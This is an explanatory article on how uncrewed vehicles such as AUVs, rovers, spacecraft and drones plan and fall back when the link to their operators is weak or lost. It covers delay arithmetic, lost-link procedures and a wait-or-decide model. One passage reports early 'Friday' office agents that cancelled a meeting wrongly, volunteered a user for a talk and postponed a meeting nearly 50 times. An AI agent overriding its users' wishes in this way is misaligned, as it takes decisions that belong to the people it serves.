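# Autonomous planning when human operators cannot be reached

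## How weak links take the operator out of the decision

In autonomous planning, a vehicle's own software chooses its next actions, without a person picking each one. Underwater vehicles, planetary rovers and drones depend on it because they work far from the operator, the person or team directing them. The operator and vehicle exchange commands and data over a communication channel called the link. A weak link is slow, delayed, intermittent, jammed or absent, and a link is lost when the operator can no longer command the vehicle at all. As the link weakens, either the software on board makes the decisions that the operator would have made, or they go unmade.

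On 10 December 2025, NASA's rover Perseverance drove 246 metres along the rim of Jezero Crater on Mars in about two and a half hours. It followed a list of waypoints from Earth, fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions, and its own software compared possible paths between them. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), says that steering from Earth in real time is impossible because Mars is on average 225 million km away. A radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to travel that far. If a boulder that nobody had spotted in the orbital images stood on the route, a picture of it would reach California 12.5 minutes after the camera took it, and an order to stop would take another 12.5 minutes to get back. The rover's software would have to deal with the boulder long before that order arrived.

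Published figures for the signal delay to Mars vary a good deal, mostly because the distance does. Earth orbits the Sun at about 150 million km and Mars at about 228 million km, so they are roughly 78 million km apart when they are on the same side of the Sun and 378 million km apart when the Sun is between them. Light takes about 4 minutes to cover the shorter distance and 21 to cover the longer, though the true extremes are slightly wider because neither orbit is an exact circle. Some figures also give the one-way time and others the round trip. The signal's route affects the delay too. Light takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, but Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, put the round trip at five to six seconds for a signal passing through relay satellites.

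### Delay, bandwidth, gaps and jamming

Delay alone takes little away from operators, who still receive all the information and keep full authority but cannot react in time. For example, a rover driver can still choose tomorrow's destination but learns that a wheel is slipping too late to correct it.

Delays are shorter under water, but the link is worse. *Adaptable Underwater Networks* (Hamilton, Holdcroft and colleagues, 2020) explains that seawater absorbs radio, and that sound is the only way to communicate over more than a couple of hundred metres. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, 200,000 times slower than radio. If an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), which has no cable to a human controller, is mapping the seabed 15 km from its support ship, a message takes 10 seconds to arrive, and a question and its answer take 20. An AUV moving at 1.5 metres per second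 covers 30 metres in that time, which is a problem near a wreck but harmless over flat mud.

The more serious loss comes from low bandwidth, meaning the link carries little data per second. If the AUV photographs something odd, sending a one-megabyte image (8 million bits) at 1 kilobit per second (kbit/s) takes 8,000 seconds, or two hours and 13 minutes.

Real modems fall on both sides of that 1 kbit/s. *Above and Below* (McConnell, Shariati and colleagues, 2026) cites commercial acoustic modems that reach 62.5 kbit/s. The modems in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026), a study of how underwater transmitters can share one channel, ran at 100 bits per second. The equipment in *The Design and Data Analysis of an Underwater Seismic Wave System* held 6 kbit/s over up to 10 km in sea trials. Range explains part of the spread. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and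 Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (Xu, Irigoien and Alouini, 2024) lists up to 100 kbit/s within 1 km, about 10 kbit/s between 5 and 100 km, and 1 kbit/s or less beyond 100 km. At those rates, the photograph would need about 13 minutes from 15 km away. But the same survey elsewhere gives only 100 bits per second to a few kbit/s for acoustic links of up to several kilometres, so a mission planned around the higher figures will sometimes have a much slower link.

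Engineers respond by sending less data. McConnell and colleagues wanted AUVs to share sonar views with a surface vessel, and measured how far they could shrink each view. They used real sonar recordings and simulated the communications. The times below are their average message sizes, and the size of the one-megabyte photograph, divided by three data rates.

| Message | Size (kbit) | At 100 bit/s | At 1 kbit/s | At 62.5 kbit/s |
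|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-megabyte photograph | 8,000 | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 2 minutes |
| Raw sonar image | 1,978 | 5.5 hours | 33 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Sonar image as a JPEG | 75 | 12.5 minutes | 75 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Coordinates of detected objects | 14 | 2.4 minutes | 14 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Detected objects reduced to rectangles | 5.6 | 56 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

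The last two rows take little bandwidth to send because software on the AUV has already sorted the pixels into real contacts and background. An operator who receives only the contacts cannot check that sorting or notice anything the software discarded. Low bandwidth therefore leaves part of the operator's job of interpreting the images to the software, even though short commands such as "stop" or "come home" still get through easily.

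A cable avoids these problems. Xu and colleagues describe tethered vehicles that operators steer in real time using live video, but the cable keeps their range short. Optical modems are another option. They carry up to 10 megabits per second, but only over some tens of metres, and they work best in clear water.

When contact is intermittent, the operator is fully available at some times and unreachable at others. Underwater gliders, which drift up and down through the ocean for weeks on very little power, surface occasionally to send their data to a satellite and collect new instructions. The gaps between these contacts follow a rough timetable, but other gaps depend on the water. Hamilton and colleagues simulated an acoustic link in the North Sea and found that in July, when warm surface water bends sound down towards the seabed, the usable range fell to about 1–1.8 km. In January it was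 longer for most transmitter positions. Two vehicles the same distance apart could therefore communicate in winter but lose contact in summer, and a change of depth could restore or break the link.

Jamming is the deliberate disruption of a link with noise or interfering signals. The vehicle may not be able to distinguish it from any other loss of contact, but an opponent tends to jam when the operator's instructions matter most and has no reason to stop on schedule. Because operators can't plan around jamming as they can around a glider's surfacing times, it is the hardest case for military vehicles.

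### What operators did when the picture came late

Research on remote control under delay began with the space programme. Adams (1961), in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, had people follow a moving target using controls with an artificial lag. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell studied how people handle stationary objects with a remote mechanical hand. Ferrell's "minimal manipulator" was a crude device that could move in two directions and grip. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, found that under certain conditions they could predict how long a delayed task would take from measurements made without delay. Some engineers had supposed that delay would make such work impossible.

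The prediction works because of how people behave. Most operators, Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reported, spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy: they made one movement without feedback, stopped until the delayed picture caught up, and then made the next. Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya (2020), in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation*, give the resulting completion time for a task of difficulty *I* as

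$$t(I) = t_r + \sum_{i=1}^{N(I)} (t_{mi} + t_{wi}) + (t_r + t_d)\,N(I) + t_g + t_d$$

where *N(I)* is the number of separate movements, $t_r$ the operator's reaction time, $t_{mi}$ and $t_{wi}$ the duration of each movement and the wait after it, $t_g$ the time to grasp the object and $t_d$ the delay in the control loop. The delay enters once for every movement and once more at the end, so it adds $(N+1)\,t_d$ in total. For a task of ten movements, a 3.5-second delay adds 38.5 seconds. The 20-second round trip to the AUV adds 3 minutes 40 seconds, and the 25 minutes to Mars and back add more than four and a half hours.

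Black, a student of Sheridan's, tested whether this held for a better machine, a mechanical arm that followed the operator's own arm and hand in six directions of movement. He delayed the camera picture by 3.5 seconds using two video recorders, one writing it onto tape and the other reading the tape 26.25 inches further along. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg. The linear relation still held, and the delay hurt most in the final positioning, which demanded the greatest precision. Black had only three subjects, but later studies of quite different machines also found that operators move and then wait. Many participants in *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability* did so at delays of only 200 to 300 milliseconds, and according to *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*,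 people driving cars remotely do the same at delays above 200 milliseconds. The threshold depends on the job. Farajiparvar and colleagues cite a trial of robotic heart stenting in which 400 milliseconds was still acceptable.

Move-and-wait works only if the vehicle and its surroundings stay still while the operator waits. This is easy to overlook in a laboratory, where objects such as wooden blocks stay put. A parked rover also stays still, but an AUV drifts in a current and a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air. The operator also needs a new picture after each move, and sending one at 1 kbit/s may take far longer than the signal delay.

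Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed supervisory control for manipulators on the Moon and beyond. The operator sends high-level commands, and a computer at the far end carries out each small sub-task using its own sensors. This takes one round trip of communication per sub-task instead of one per movement.

McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tried the idea on a screen, with a pair of simulated fingers that had to put a block into a hole. Operators could steer directly or call one of three automatic routines: pick up the block, search for the hole, or lower the block and let go. While a routine ran, steering had no effect, but the operator could switch the routine off. The routines had some advantages when direct control was difficult, but they required more training. They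 relieved the operator's attention more than they shortened the task. Weak links are bad at supplying pictures, but McCandlish noted, on anecdotal evidence, that operators wanted a picture during the automatic portions to stay confident that the routine was doing what they had intended.

### What the operator does, and which parts software can take

In Sheridan's later chapter *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, the human sends the machine goals, constraints, plans, contingencies, assumptions, suggestions and orders. The machine reports its accomplishments and difficulties, and sends raw sensor data on request. Fong's *Space Telerobotics* quotes Sheridan's definition of a telerobot as a machine that acts as a robot "for short periods" while a human monitors it and reprograms it from time to time. A weak link lengthens these periods, so the machine encounters more situations that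 its last orders did not cover.

Suppose the AUV's sonar detects a fishing net across its path. An operator who could see everything at once would do four things.

With a working link, the operator would notice that something is wrong. Software does this well for anything with an expected value, such as depth, speed, battery charge or the distance to the nearest echo, but badly for things nobody thought to measure. Hamilton and colleagues describe a scheme that transfers only this task from the operator to the robot. The robot confirms that it has reached its checkpoints but otherwise stays silent while its measurements match the prediction, and it sends a priority message when they don't. The control centre then decides whether to change the mission. This saves a great deal of bandwidth, but it works only if the priority message gets through and the vehicle can wait for the reply.

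The next step is to diagnose the echo, which may be a net, a shoal of fish, a rock missing from the chart, or a fault in the sonar. Each calls for a different response. Software can test the explanations its designers listed, for instance by looking again from another angle, but a person can also think of new ones. The operator's absence probably does the most harm at this step. Even when the operator is there, low bandwidth weakens diagnosis because the operator sees only filtered evidence.

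Weighing the options is mostly arithmetic once somebody has said what matters. The AUV could climb over the net, go round it or abandon that stretch of seabed, and a computer can estimate the time, energy and risk of each option faster than a person can. But it cannot work out from its sensors how many hours of mapping it is worth losing to avoid a 2 percent risk to the vehicle. Humans have to set that trade-off, and the software will apply it even if they set it poorly.

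Last, the operator would authorise an action, which is a matter of responsibility more than skill. If the way round the net leads out of the survey area and into a shipping lane, someone with the authority to permit it must do so. Software can check whether permission has been given but cannot give it. The usual substitute is a set of preset limits on place, time, risk or action, which humans fix before contact ends and the vehicle may not change. People therefore authorise actions in advance, before they know about the net. For situations the orders do not cover at all, designers generally provide a fallback behaviour, a fixed action such as returning or landing.

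### Planning terms, with the seabed survey as an example

A goal is a result that the vehicle should bring about. The AUV's first goal is to map the area at a given level of detail. Its second is to come back, which people forget to write down because it is so obvious. A plan is a set of actions, with their order and timing, that should achieve the goals. The plan here is to follow 20 parallel tracks, each 2 km long. At 1.5 metres per second, each track takes 22 minutes. The planners expect each track to use 3 percent of the battery, which leaves 40 percent of a full charge for the 15 km back to the ship and a safety margin.

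Execution monitoring means comparing what happens with what the plan expected. After six tracks, the battery should be at 82 percent. It is at 76 because a current missing from the forecast is making the AUV use 4 percent per track to hold its speed. Nothing has failed, and a low-battery alarm would not go off for hours. Only the comparison with the plan reveals that the AUV can't finish its tracks and get home, because 14 more tracks at 4 percent each would leave 20 percent, and the trip home needs about 30 at the new rate.

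Replanning means changing the remaining plan when conditions differ from what the planners expected. With 40 percent held back, the AUV has enough energy for nine more tracks instead of 14. It might run those nine at the original spacing and leave a strip of seabed unmapped, or spread them out and cover the whole area in less detail. The choice depends on what the map is for. If the planners foresaw a strong current and wrote the shorter survey in advance, as a branch for the vehicle to take when the battery reading is low enough, the AUV is following a contingency plan. If it works out the new tracks itself during the mission, that is adaptive planning.

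Adaptability is how far a vehicle can change its plan or goals to suit new conditions. An AUV that can only continue or abort is not very adaptable, and in this current the mission would lose either the map or the vehicle. An AUV that can drop, respace and reorder its tracks is more adaptable.

Predictability is how well someone can foresee what the vehicle will do, so it varies from person to person. The engineer who wrote the replanning rules and knows about the current could work out that the AUV will stop after 15 tracks and head for home nearly two hours early. The crew on the support ship know only the original plan, so without a message from the vehicle, they will think it is still about 10 km away, on its way home, when it surfaces beside them.

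## Fallback behaviours when contact is lost

The simplest substitute for an operator is a timer with a fixed response. Onboard software measures the time since the last command, and when that time passes a limit, the vehicle carries out a fallback behaviour. Humans choose both the limit and the behaviour in advance, so the software doesn't have to plan or determine why the commands stopped. Spacecraft and uncrewed aircraft both use this arrangement, but a spacecraft can usually wait for days in empty space, while an aircraft may have only minutes and shares the sky with other aircraft that must avoid it.

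### The command-loss timer on a spacecraft

NASA's Cassini orbited Saturn from 2004 to 2017, so far away that its signals took well over an hour to reach Earth. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes Cassini's command-loss timer, which counted down from several days and reset with every command from Earth. If it reached zero, the software was designed to respond as if a fault was keeping commands out.

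The fault could be on the ground, such as a broken antenna. It could also be on board: the spacecraft might be pointing the wrong way, or an earlier command might have switched off its receiver by mistake. The timer could not distinguish between these, so Cassini tried one remedy after another:

1. It went into safe mode. It stopped its stored sequence of commands, switched off everything non-essential and put its radio into a known state. It also turned its main antenna towards the Sun, which from Saturn is roughly the direction of Earth.
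2. It waited 15 hours while the operators tried to reach it in this new state.
3. If no command arrived, it began swapping radio parts for their spares, one group at a time, and waited five to seven hours after each group. That left room for a signal to make the round trip, which takes up to about three hours.
4. At the end of the cycle, it switched to its second main computer and began again.
5. As soon as a command got through, the cycle stopped, the timer went back to its starting value, and the spacecraft kept the settings that had worked.

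Most of the spacecraft's other fault responses switched themselves off after their last step, so that a false alarm could not keep them running forever. Morgan notes that the command-loss response did not switch itself off. If it had stopped while the receiver was still dead, nobody could have restarted it.

JPL's spacecraft design guide *Fault Protection* (1995) calls for a safe state that a spacecraft can maintain for at least two weeks. Onboard software should handle a fault only if operators cannot practically respond or the fault needs action within those two weeks. Protecting the hardware comes first, then receiving commands, then sending data. The fallback gives people on Earth time to diagnose the fault, but less science gets done because the software does not resume an ordinary command sequence after stopping it.

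Even in space, stopping is not always safe. A spacecraft arriving at a planet has to fire its engine at the right moment or it will fly past. During events like this, JPL reverses the usual priorities, so the software completes the manoeuvre before it protects the spacecraft.

### What an uncrewed aircraft can do

An aircraft has five main options. Continuing along the flight plan is predictable, but it may take the aircraft further from its operator and into busier airspace. Loitering, or circling at a fixed point, uses fuel but gives the link time to recover. Returning to base brings the aircraft back to people who can handle it, though possibly against the flow of traffic. Landing somewhere closer shortens the flight but requires a free landing site. As a last resort, the aircraft can end the flight deliberately, for instance by stopping the engine over empty ground, sacrificing itself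 to protect people.

*Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, describes the usual order of events. If the link gets worse and stays bad for a set decision time, the aircraft declares a lost link, and its transponder, which identifies it on radar screens, switches to code 7400. The aircraft then generally keeps to its current route for a while so that air traffic controllers can react, before beginning the next part of its procedure, such as a hold or a diversion. If the link comes back, the operator and the controllers still have to agree on how the aircraft rejoins its flight plan.

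A 2020 working paper for a panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, put the decision time at 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles (56 km) of the departure or arrival airport and at 4 minutes elsewhere.

### Why aviation wants standard procedures

Controllers cannot tell a lost-link aircraft to turn, so they need to know where it will go in order to move other traffic around it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved large uncrewed aircraft through individual certificates. *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2019), an FAA report on traffic around airports, points out that these certificates have no standard format and were never meant to inform controllers. A controller might not find the lost-link procedure in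 time, and the certificate may not include one. In earlier FAA research, controllers cared more about knowing the procedure than about which procedure it was.

RTCA, a US standards organisation, published a common set of procedures called DO-400 in 2023. According to an engineer who worked on it, quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*, everyone in the airspace should be able to trust an aircraft's behaviour without knowing its type or operator. An arriving aircraft flies to the last point that controllers cleared it to. If it is already on a standard arrival route, it completes that route. It then goes to the start of the published approach named in its flight plan, follows the approach and lands. The ICAO paper proposes something similar, modelled on what crewed aircraft do when their radios fail, because controllers already know those procedures.

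Neither document is a binding rule. The FAA would have to adopt DO-400 before it became official guidance, and the ICAO paper went to a panel for discussion. ICAO does have requirements for remotely piloted aircraft, but the same engineer describes them as too general for designers to apply uniformly. When DO-400 appeared, the US therefore still relied on case-by-case approval for large aircraft, with code 7400 as the common signal. Drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) had to stay below 400 feet, which kept them mostly clear of other traffic.

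### How much warning controllers need

In a second FAA report, Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020) tested the timing with ten working controllers from seven US facilities. Each controller handled simulated high-altitude traffic in airspace based on two sectors of the Oakland control centre in California. In 12 half-hour scenarios, an uncrewed aircraft lost its link and later turned onto a fallback route. In a thirteenth, the aircraft lost its link but kept to its flight plan, and in a fourteenth, no link failed.

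The 12 scenarios combined two delays with three ways of delivering the route. Controllers learned the route either 1 or 4 minutes after code 7400 appeared, and the aircraft turned either 2 or 4 minutes after that. The operator read the route over the radio, a supervisor handed over a printed copy, or the route appeared on the controller's screen, ready to accept. The researchers counted losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, and measured flight times, radio calls and how long controllers took to enter the new route. The controllers also rated their workload every three minutes and answered a questionnaire after each scenario.

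How the route was delivered made the biggest difference. Controllers finished entering it after an average of 63 seconds with the automatic version, 110 seconds with the printed copy and 228 seconds when the operator read it out. The last figure is nearly twice the shorter delay before the turn, so many aircraft had turned before the controller finished. Overall safety ratings, in the same order, were 9.4, 8.7 and 7.7 out of 10. However, one controller using the automatic version never entered a route because he did not notice the small marker announcing it.

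Controllers gave lower ratings when they could still talk to the operator. In that scenario, the operator dictated a seven-part route on a busy frequency, and the controller had to read it back and type it in. In the other scenarios, voice contact was lost and the route arrived on paper or on screen. The study therefore could not separate the effect of voice contact from the effect of dictation. The researchers expect that voice contact would be acceptable if the route were sent another way.

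The study recommends informing controllers within 2 minutes and then allowing at least 4 minutes before the aircraft turns. The 2-minute limit is a compromise, since the study tested only notification delays of 1 and 4 minutes. Controllers rated the effect of the 1-minute delay at 8.4 out of 10 and the 4-minute delay at 3.7, although they could work with either. The 4-minute wait before the turn has better support from the entry times, because nearly all controllers finished within 7 minutes and the slowest took more than 10. The safety ratings were less clear. With the longer wait before the turn, controllers rated their resolution of the lost link slightly safer (9.0 against 8.7) but the scenario as a whole slightly less safe (8.4 against 8.7).

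The study recorded only three losses of separation, none involving the lost-link aircraft, so the advice rests more on opinions and typing speeds than on measured danger. The controllers also knew beforehand how long the delays would be if a link failed, and some found the traffic lighter than at work, so they might well need longer in a real emergency. Even with a four-minute delay, the faster aircraft in the simulation, which flew at 330 knots, would cover 22 nautical miles before turning.

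These aircraft turned at a named point on their route instead of after a set time. A controller who knows the point can enter the new route at once, and the operator can check before the flight that the route avoids restricted airspace. An aircraft on a timer turns wherever it is when the time runs out.

### Fallback routes near airports

Thompson and colleagues' earlier simulation was set around a simplified Oakland airport and used five pairs of controllers, one handling arrivals and the other departures. The researchers wrote the fallback routes as notes on the standard charts, and operators kept voice contact throughout. Twelve of the 15 scenarios included at least one lost link. The controllers said the easiest case was an arriving aircraft that lost its link and continued to its planned runway.

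Departing aircraft had to return, either directly or after one circuit in a holding pattern. The direct return produced eight losses of separation, with a median duration of 218 seconds, and the return after a circuit produced five, with a median of 140 seconds. The circuit may have helped by giving the arrivals controller time to make room, but the numbers are too small for a statistical test, and the controllers ranked this procedure as slightly harder. The researchers would let each airport choose its own procedure, provided that all uncrewed aircraft there follow the same one.

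In both FAA simulations, skilled controllers resolved most conflicts before they became losses of separation, which makes it hard to judge the routes themselves. Sakakeeny and colleagues at NASA ran a simulation without controllers. They replayed about 4,700 flights recorded around Fort Worth, Texas, and neighbouring regions on the morning of 18 January 2022. They added 99 simulated flights by uncrewed Cessna 208s, which are small cargo planes, all bound for Fort Worth Alliance Airport. These flights followed nine routes, with 11 flights on each at ten-minute intervals.

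For each flight, the researchers counted the aircraft that came within 1,000 feet vertically and within a set horizontal distance, normally 3 nautical miles near the airport and 5 elsewhere. The recorded aircraft could not react, so the count shows roughly how many aircraft a controller or another pilot would have had to move. The table gives two median counts for each route, one with each distance applied to the whole flight.

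| Flight from | Route | Aircraft within 3 nautical miles | Aircraft within 5 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lubbock | Flight plan | 3 | 4 |
| Lubbock | Standard lost-link procedure | 3 | 4 |
| Austin | Flight plan | 2 | 6 |
| Austin | Standard lost-link procedure | 3 | 4 |
| Little Rock | Flight plan | 3 | 6 |
| Little Rock | Standard lost-link procedure | 3 | 4 |
| Shreveport | Flight plan | 5 | 7 |
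| Shreveport | Standard lost-link procedure | 6 | 8 |
| Shreveport | Detour around the busiest airspace | 3 | 4 |

For Austin and Little Rock, the standard procedure looks better than the flight plan at 5 nautical miles but no better at 3. The two Lubbock routes are identical. The procedure did worst for flights from Shreveport, to the east. The published approach begins north-west of the airport, so an aircraft flying straight to its starting point crosses the whole Dallas-Fort Worth area and passes over one of the world's busiest airports. A controller could easily foresee this path but would have to clear a lot of traffic from it. The detour halved the count.

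The NASA team tested only one morning, which it chose as a busy period. Even on a single route, results varied widely with the flight's arrival time, in the most extreme case from no aircraft to eight. The medians are therefore a poor guide to what any one lost-link flight would meet. They do show that the same rule applied everywhere can suit three directions of arrival and be a bad choice for the fourth.

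### Where fixed responses fail

A timer that measures silence can run out when nothing is wrong. If Cassini's operators had sent nothing for several days, its timer would have run out and interrupted the healthy spacecraft's observations. JPL's guide allows for such false alarms but requires that, outside critical events, they not endanger the spacecraft or the mission. It also calls for two independent detections before any drastic response that a single faulty sensor could otherwise trigger. An aircraft's decision time serves a similar purpose, since a ten-second dropout should not send the aircraft home. A longer wait prevents more false alarms but delays the response to a real loss of contact.

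A fallback can also start correctly and then follow a route that no longer works. Thompson and colleagues simulated this at an airport. An aircraft had filed an arrival that matched the forecast wind, but after it lost its link, the wind shifted and the airport reversed the direction of its traffic. The aircraft still landed in the original direction, against the traffic. Controllers held other flights on the ground, and departures fell to about 20 per scenario, compared with nearly 27 when an arriving lost-link aircraft landed with the traffic. The controllers ranked this procedure as the hardest of all. The survey AUV would have the same problem if a fishing net lay between it and its support ship, because returning in a straight line would take it into the net.

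Other fallbacks fail to start. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal reported that operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter should have returned to base, but a Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said, "That did not happen as planned." It flew 23 miles (37 km) north-west, into the restricted airspace around Washington. Another spokesman, in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, said that it was about 40 miles from the capital, although some headlines placed it above the city.

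The operators regained control by moving to another ground control station. The Navy found a software fault, and The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an unfortunate action by a user contributed to the incident. The trouble arose because the helicopter's programmed response to a lost link did not run.

JPL's guide mentions numerous cases in which a spacecraft's backup failed to take over when the main system stopped working. A fallback rarely runs in normal service, so a fault in it can stay hidden until it is needed, unless engineers trigger the fallback on purpose beforehand.

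If an aircraft neither responds to its operator's commands nor carries out its fallback, only outside intervention can stop it. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) mentions that the US Air Force had to take down one of its own Reaper drones over Afghanistan in September 2009.

Finally, a fallback can work as designed and still be wrong for the AUV's location. In open water, surfacing is an excellent response. It takes little energy, a buoyant AUV can do it even with a dead motor, and at the surface the AUV can use a satellite link and a ship can pick it up. Under an ice shelf, trying to surface pins the AUV against the ice, where it has no satellite link and no ship can reach it. There, it should first return to open water, which takes battery power, a working motor and a fairly accurate estimate of its position. Engineers can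 programme separate fallbacks for open water and ice, but the AUV must then reliably detect whether there is ice above it.

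## Deciding whether to wait, ask or act

A command-loss timer runs for a preset time, whatever the vehicle is doing, but the harm from waiting and the value of an answer both change during a mission. A parked rover can often wait overnight for instructions and lose little, while an AUV holding its position against a current drains its battery. The software can choose better if it treats contacting the operator as one more possible action and weighs its drawbacks and likely benefits against those of deciding alone.

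### Handing a decision over and taking it back

Much of the theory comes from office software. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence made up of two kinds of step. One gives the decision to a person or a program, usually for a limited time. The other gains time by changing what everyone else expects, for instance by postponing a meeting. In the paper's notation, H(5)A means that a human has five minutes to answer before the software agent decides. HDHA means that the agent asks the human, gains time, asks again and then decides itself.

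If the quality of each party's decision stays constant, the expected value of asking a human and taking the decision back at time *T* is

$$EU = \int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt \;+\; [Q_A - W(T)]\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt$$

where *P(t)* is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and *W(t)* is the cost of having delayed until *t*. The first term covers replies that come in time, and the second covers the cases in which the agent has to decide.

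Scerri and colleagues developed this after a simpler method failed in their research group at the University of Southern California. Each researcher had a software assistant, called Friday, which had to tell colleagues whether its user would make it to a meeting. The first version learned when to consult its user from that user's past choices. If no answer came, it went on waiting while the others sat in the meeting room, so the researchers added a five-minute limit. One Friday then reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

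According to their model, a five-minute limit works well when the agent's decision is about as good as the user's, but very badly when the user's is ten times better. The replacement used a Markov decision process, a method that finds the best action for every situation by considering what might follow. It covered 2,800 situations per meeting, which differed by details such as the user's location and the time left. It effectively ruled out a fourth postponement.

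Ten people used this version between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agent usually made at least half of those changes on its own. Scerri and colleagues report that this version never repeated the earlier version's serious mistakes. This is encouraging evidence from real use, but the study had no comparison group, and the researchers were users themselves. Some users also adapted to the software by coming to meetings a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late.

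The value of each option depends heavily on whether the person can answer. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the calculated values were 14.8 for deciding at once, 41.9 for asking and then taking the decision back, and −277 for waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first and deciding at once both scored 14.6, and adding a postponement lowered the score to 7.7. Extra time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate. If a reply is unlikely, the extra time is wasted, and if a reply is very likely, it will probably come soon anyway.

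Users could also set limits in advance by forbidding particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime or deciding without them in certain situations. Ten such rules removed 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in one version of the model, so the software had fewer strategies to search but still had many decisions to make.

### When to stop waiting

One of their results seems odd for a vehicle. If the chance of a reply stays the same from minute to minute and each minute of delay does no more harm than the last, an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely, because the trade-off never changes. In the office, the harm did grow faster as more people sat waiting. A vehicle on a weak link has another reason to stop waiting, because silence is evidence that the link is dead.

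Let *p(t)* be the probability that the link still works after *t* minutes of silence, λ the chance per minute of a reply if it does, *G* the gain from a human decision over the machine's own, and *c* the cost per minute of delay. Waiting pays as long as

$$p(t)\,\lambda\,G > c$$

By Bayes' rule, with a prior probability $p_0$ that the link works,

$$p(t) = \frac{p_0\,e^{-\lambda t}}{p_0\,e^{-\lambda t} + 1 - p_0}$$

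This probability only falls as the silence continues, so once waiting stops paying, it doesn't start paying again. Setting the two sides equal gives the time to stop:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\cdot\frac{\lambda G - c}{c}\right)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the survey AUV finds a fishing net across its track and asks the support ship what to do. The link has an 80 percent chance of working. If it works, replies arrive at a rate of 0.2 per minute, so the average wait is five minutes. A human decision scores 50 points more than the AUV's own, and each minute of delay subtracts 2 points.

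At first, waiting another minute gains an expected 0.8 × 0.2 × 50 = 8 points and loses 2. The probability that the link works falls to 60 percent after 5 minutes of silence, 35 percent after 10 minutes and 20 percent after about 14 minutes. At that point, the expected gain from another minute only equals the 2 points lost by waiting, so the AUV should decide for itself.

With this limit, the AUV has a 75 percent chance of getting an answer, waits 6.5 minutes on average, and gains about 24 points compared with deciding at once. Stopping after 10 or 20 minutes instead reduces the gain by only about one point, but a limit of 80 minutes would eliminate it.

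The next table changes one estimate at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Estimate | Original value | New value | Stop waiting after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as above | – | – | 14 minutes |
| Prior chance that the link works | 80% | 50% | 7 minutes |
| | | 95% | 22 minutes |
| Reply rate per minute | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 minutes |
| | | 0.1 | 18 minutes |
| | | 0.4 | 9 minutes |
| Gain from a human decision | 50 | 25 | 9 minutes |
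| | | 100 | 18 minutes |
| Cost per minute | 2 | 1 | 18 minutes |
| | | 4 | 9 minutes |

The reply rate has a less obvious effect than the other factors. If operators are somewhat slower to answer, the AUV should wait longer, because a short silence is weaker evidence that the link has failed. If they are slower still, it should not wait at all, because the answer would not be worth the delay.

Some of these errors do little harm. Software that puts the prior at 50 percent when it is actually 80 stops waiting after 7 minutes and loses about 3 points. An error in the reply rate can do more harm. If operators take 20 minutes on average, the 14-minute wait leaves the AUV slightly worse off than deciding at once. Overrating the machine's own judgement is probably the most harmful mistake. If the software put the gain from a human decision at 12 points instead of 50, it would never ask, and would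 lose all 24 points. Scerri and colleagues found a similar mixture when they varied the weights in their model. Small changes around the values in use made little difference, but in other ranges they changed the agent's behaviour sharply.

The formula also assumes that a reply could arrive at any moment. Over a long distance, a system can infer nothing from silence until a signal has had time to go there and back, but losses from delay start at once. With the values in this example, asking would not be worthwhile if the minimum delay were more than about 12 minutes. A rover on Mars, 25 minutes from an answer, would have to do other useful work while it waited to make asking worthwhile.

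The AUV can do the equivalent of postponing the meeting by surveying other tracks while it waits. If this reduces the loss from delay to half a point per minute, it can wait 22 minutes and gain about 35 points. Rearranging its tracks is therefore worth up to 11 points.

The preset limits still apply after the wait ends. If the way round the net leads into a forbidden shipping lane, the AUV has to take another option. The same problem is far more serious for an armed vehicle waiting for permission to use force.

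### Planning the next contact

So far the AUV has stayed in place while waiting for an answer, but moving can often improve its chance of getting one. Suppose that surfacing, asking and diving again would take 10 minutes. At 2 points per minute, this loses 20 points, so surfacing is worthwhile if the chance of getting an answer worth 50 points is above 40 percent.

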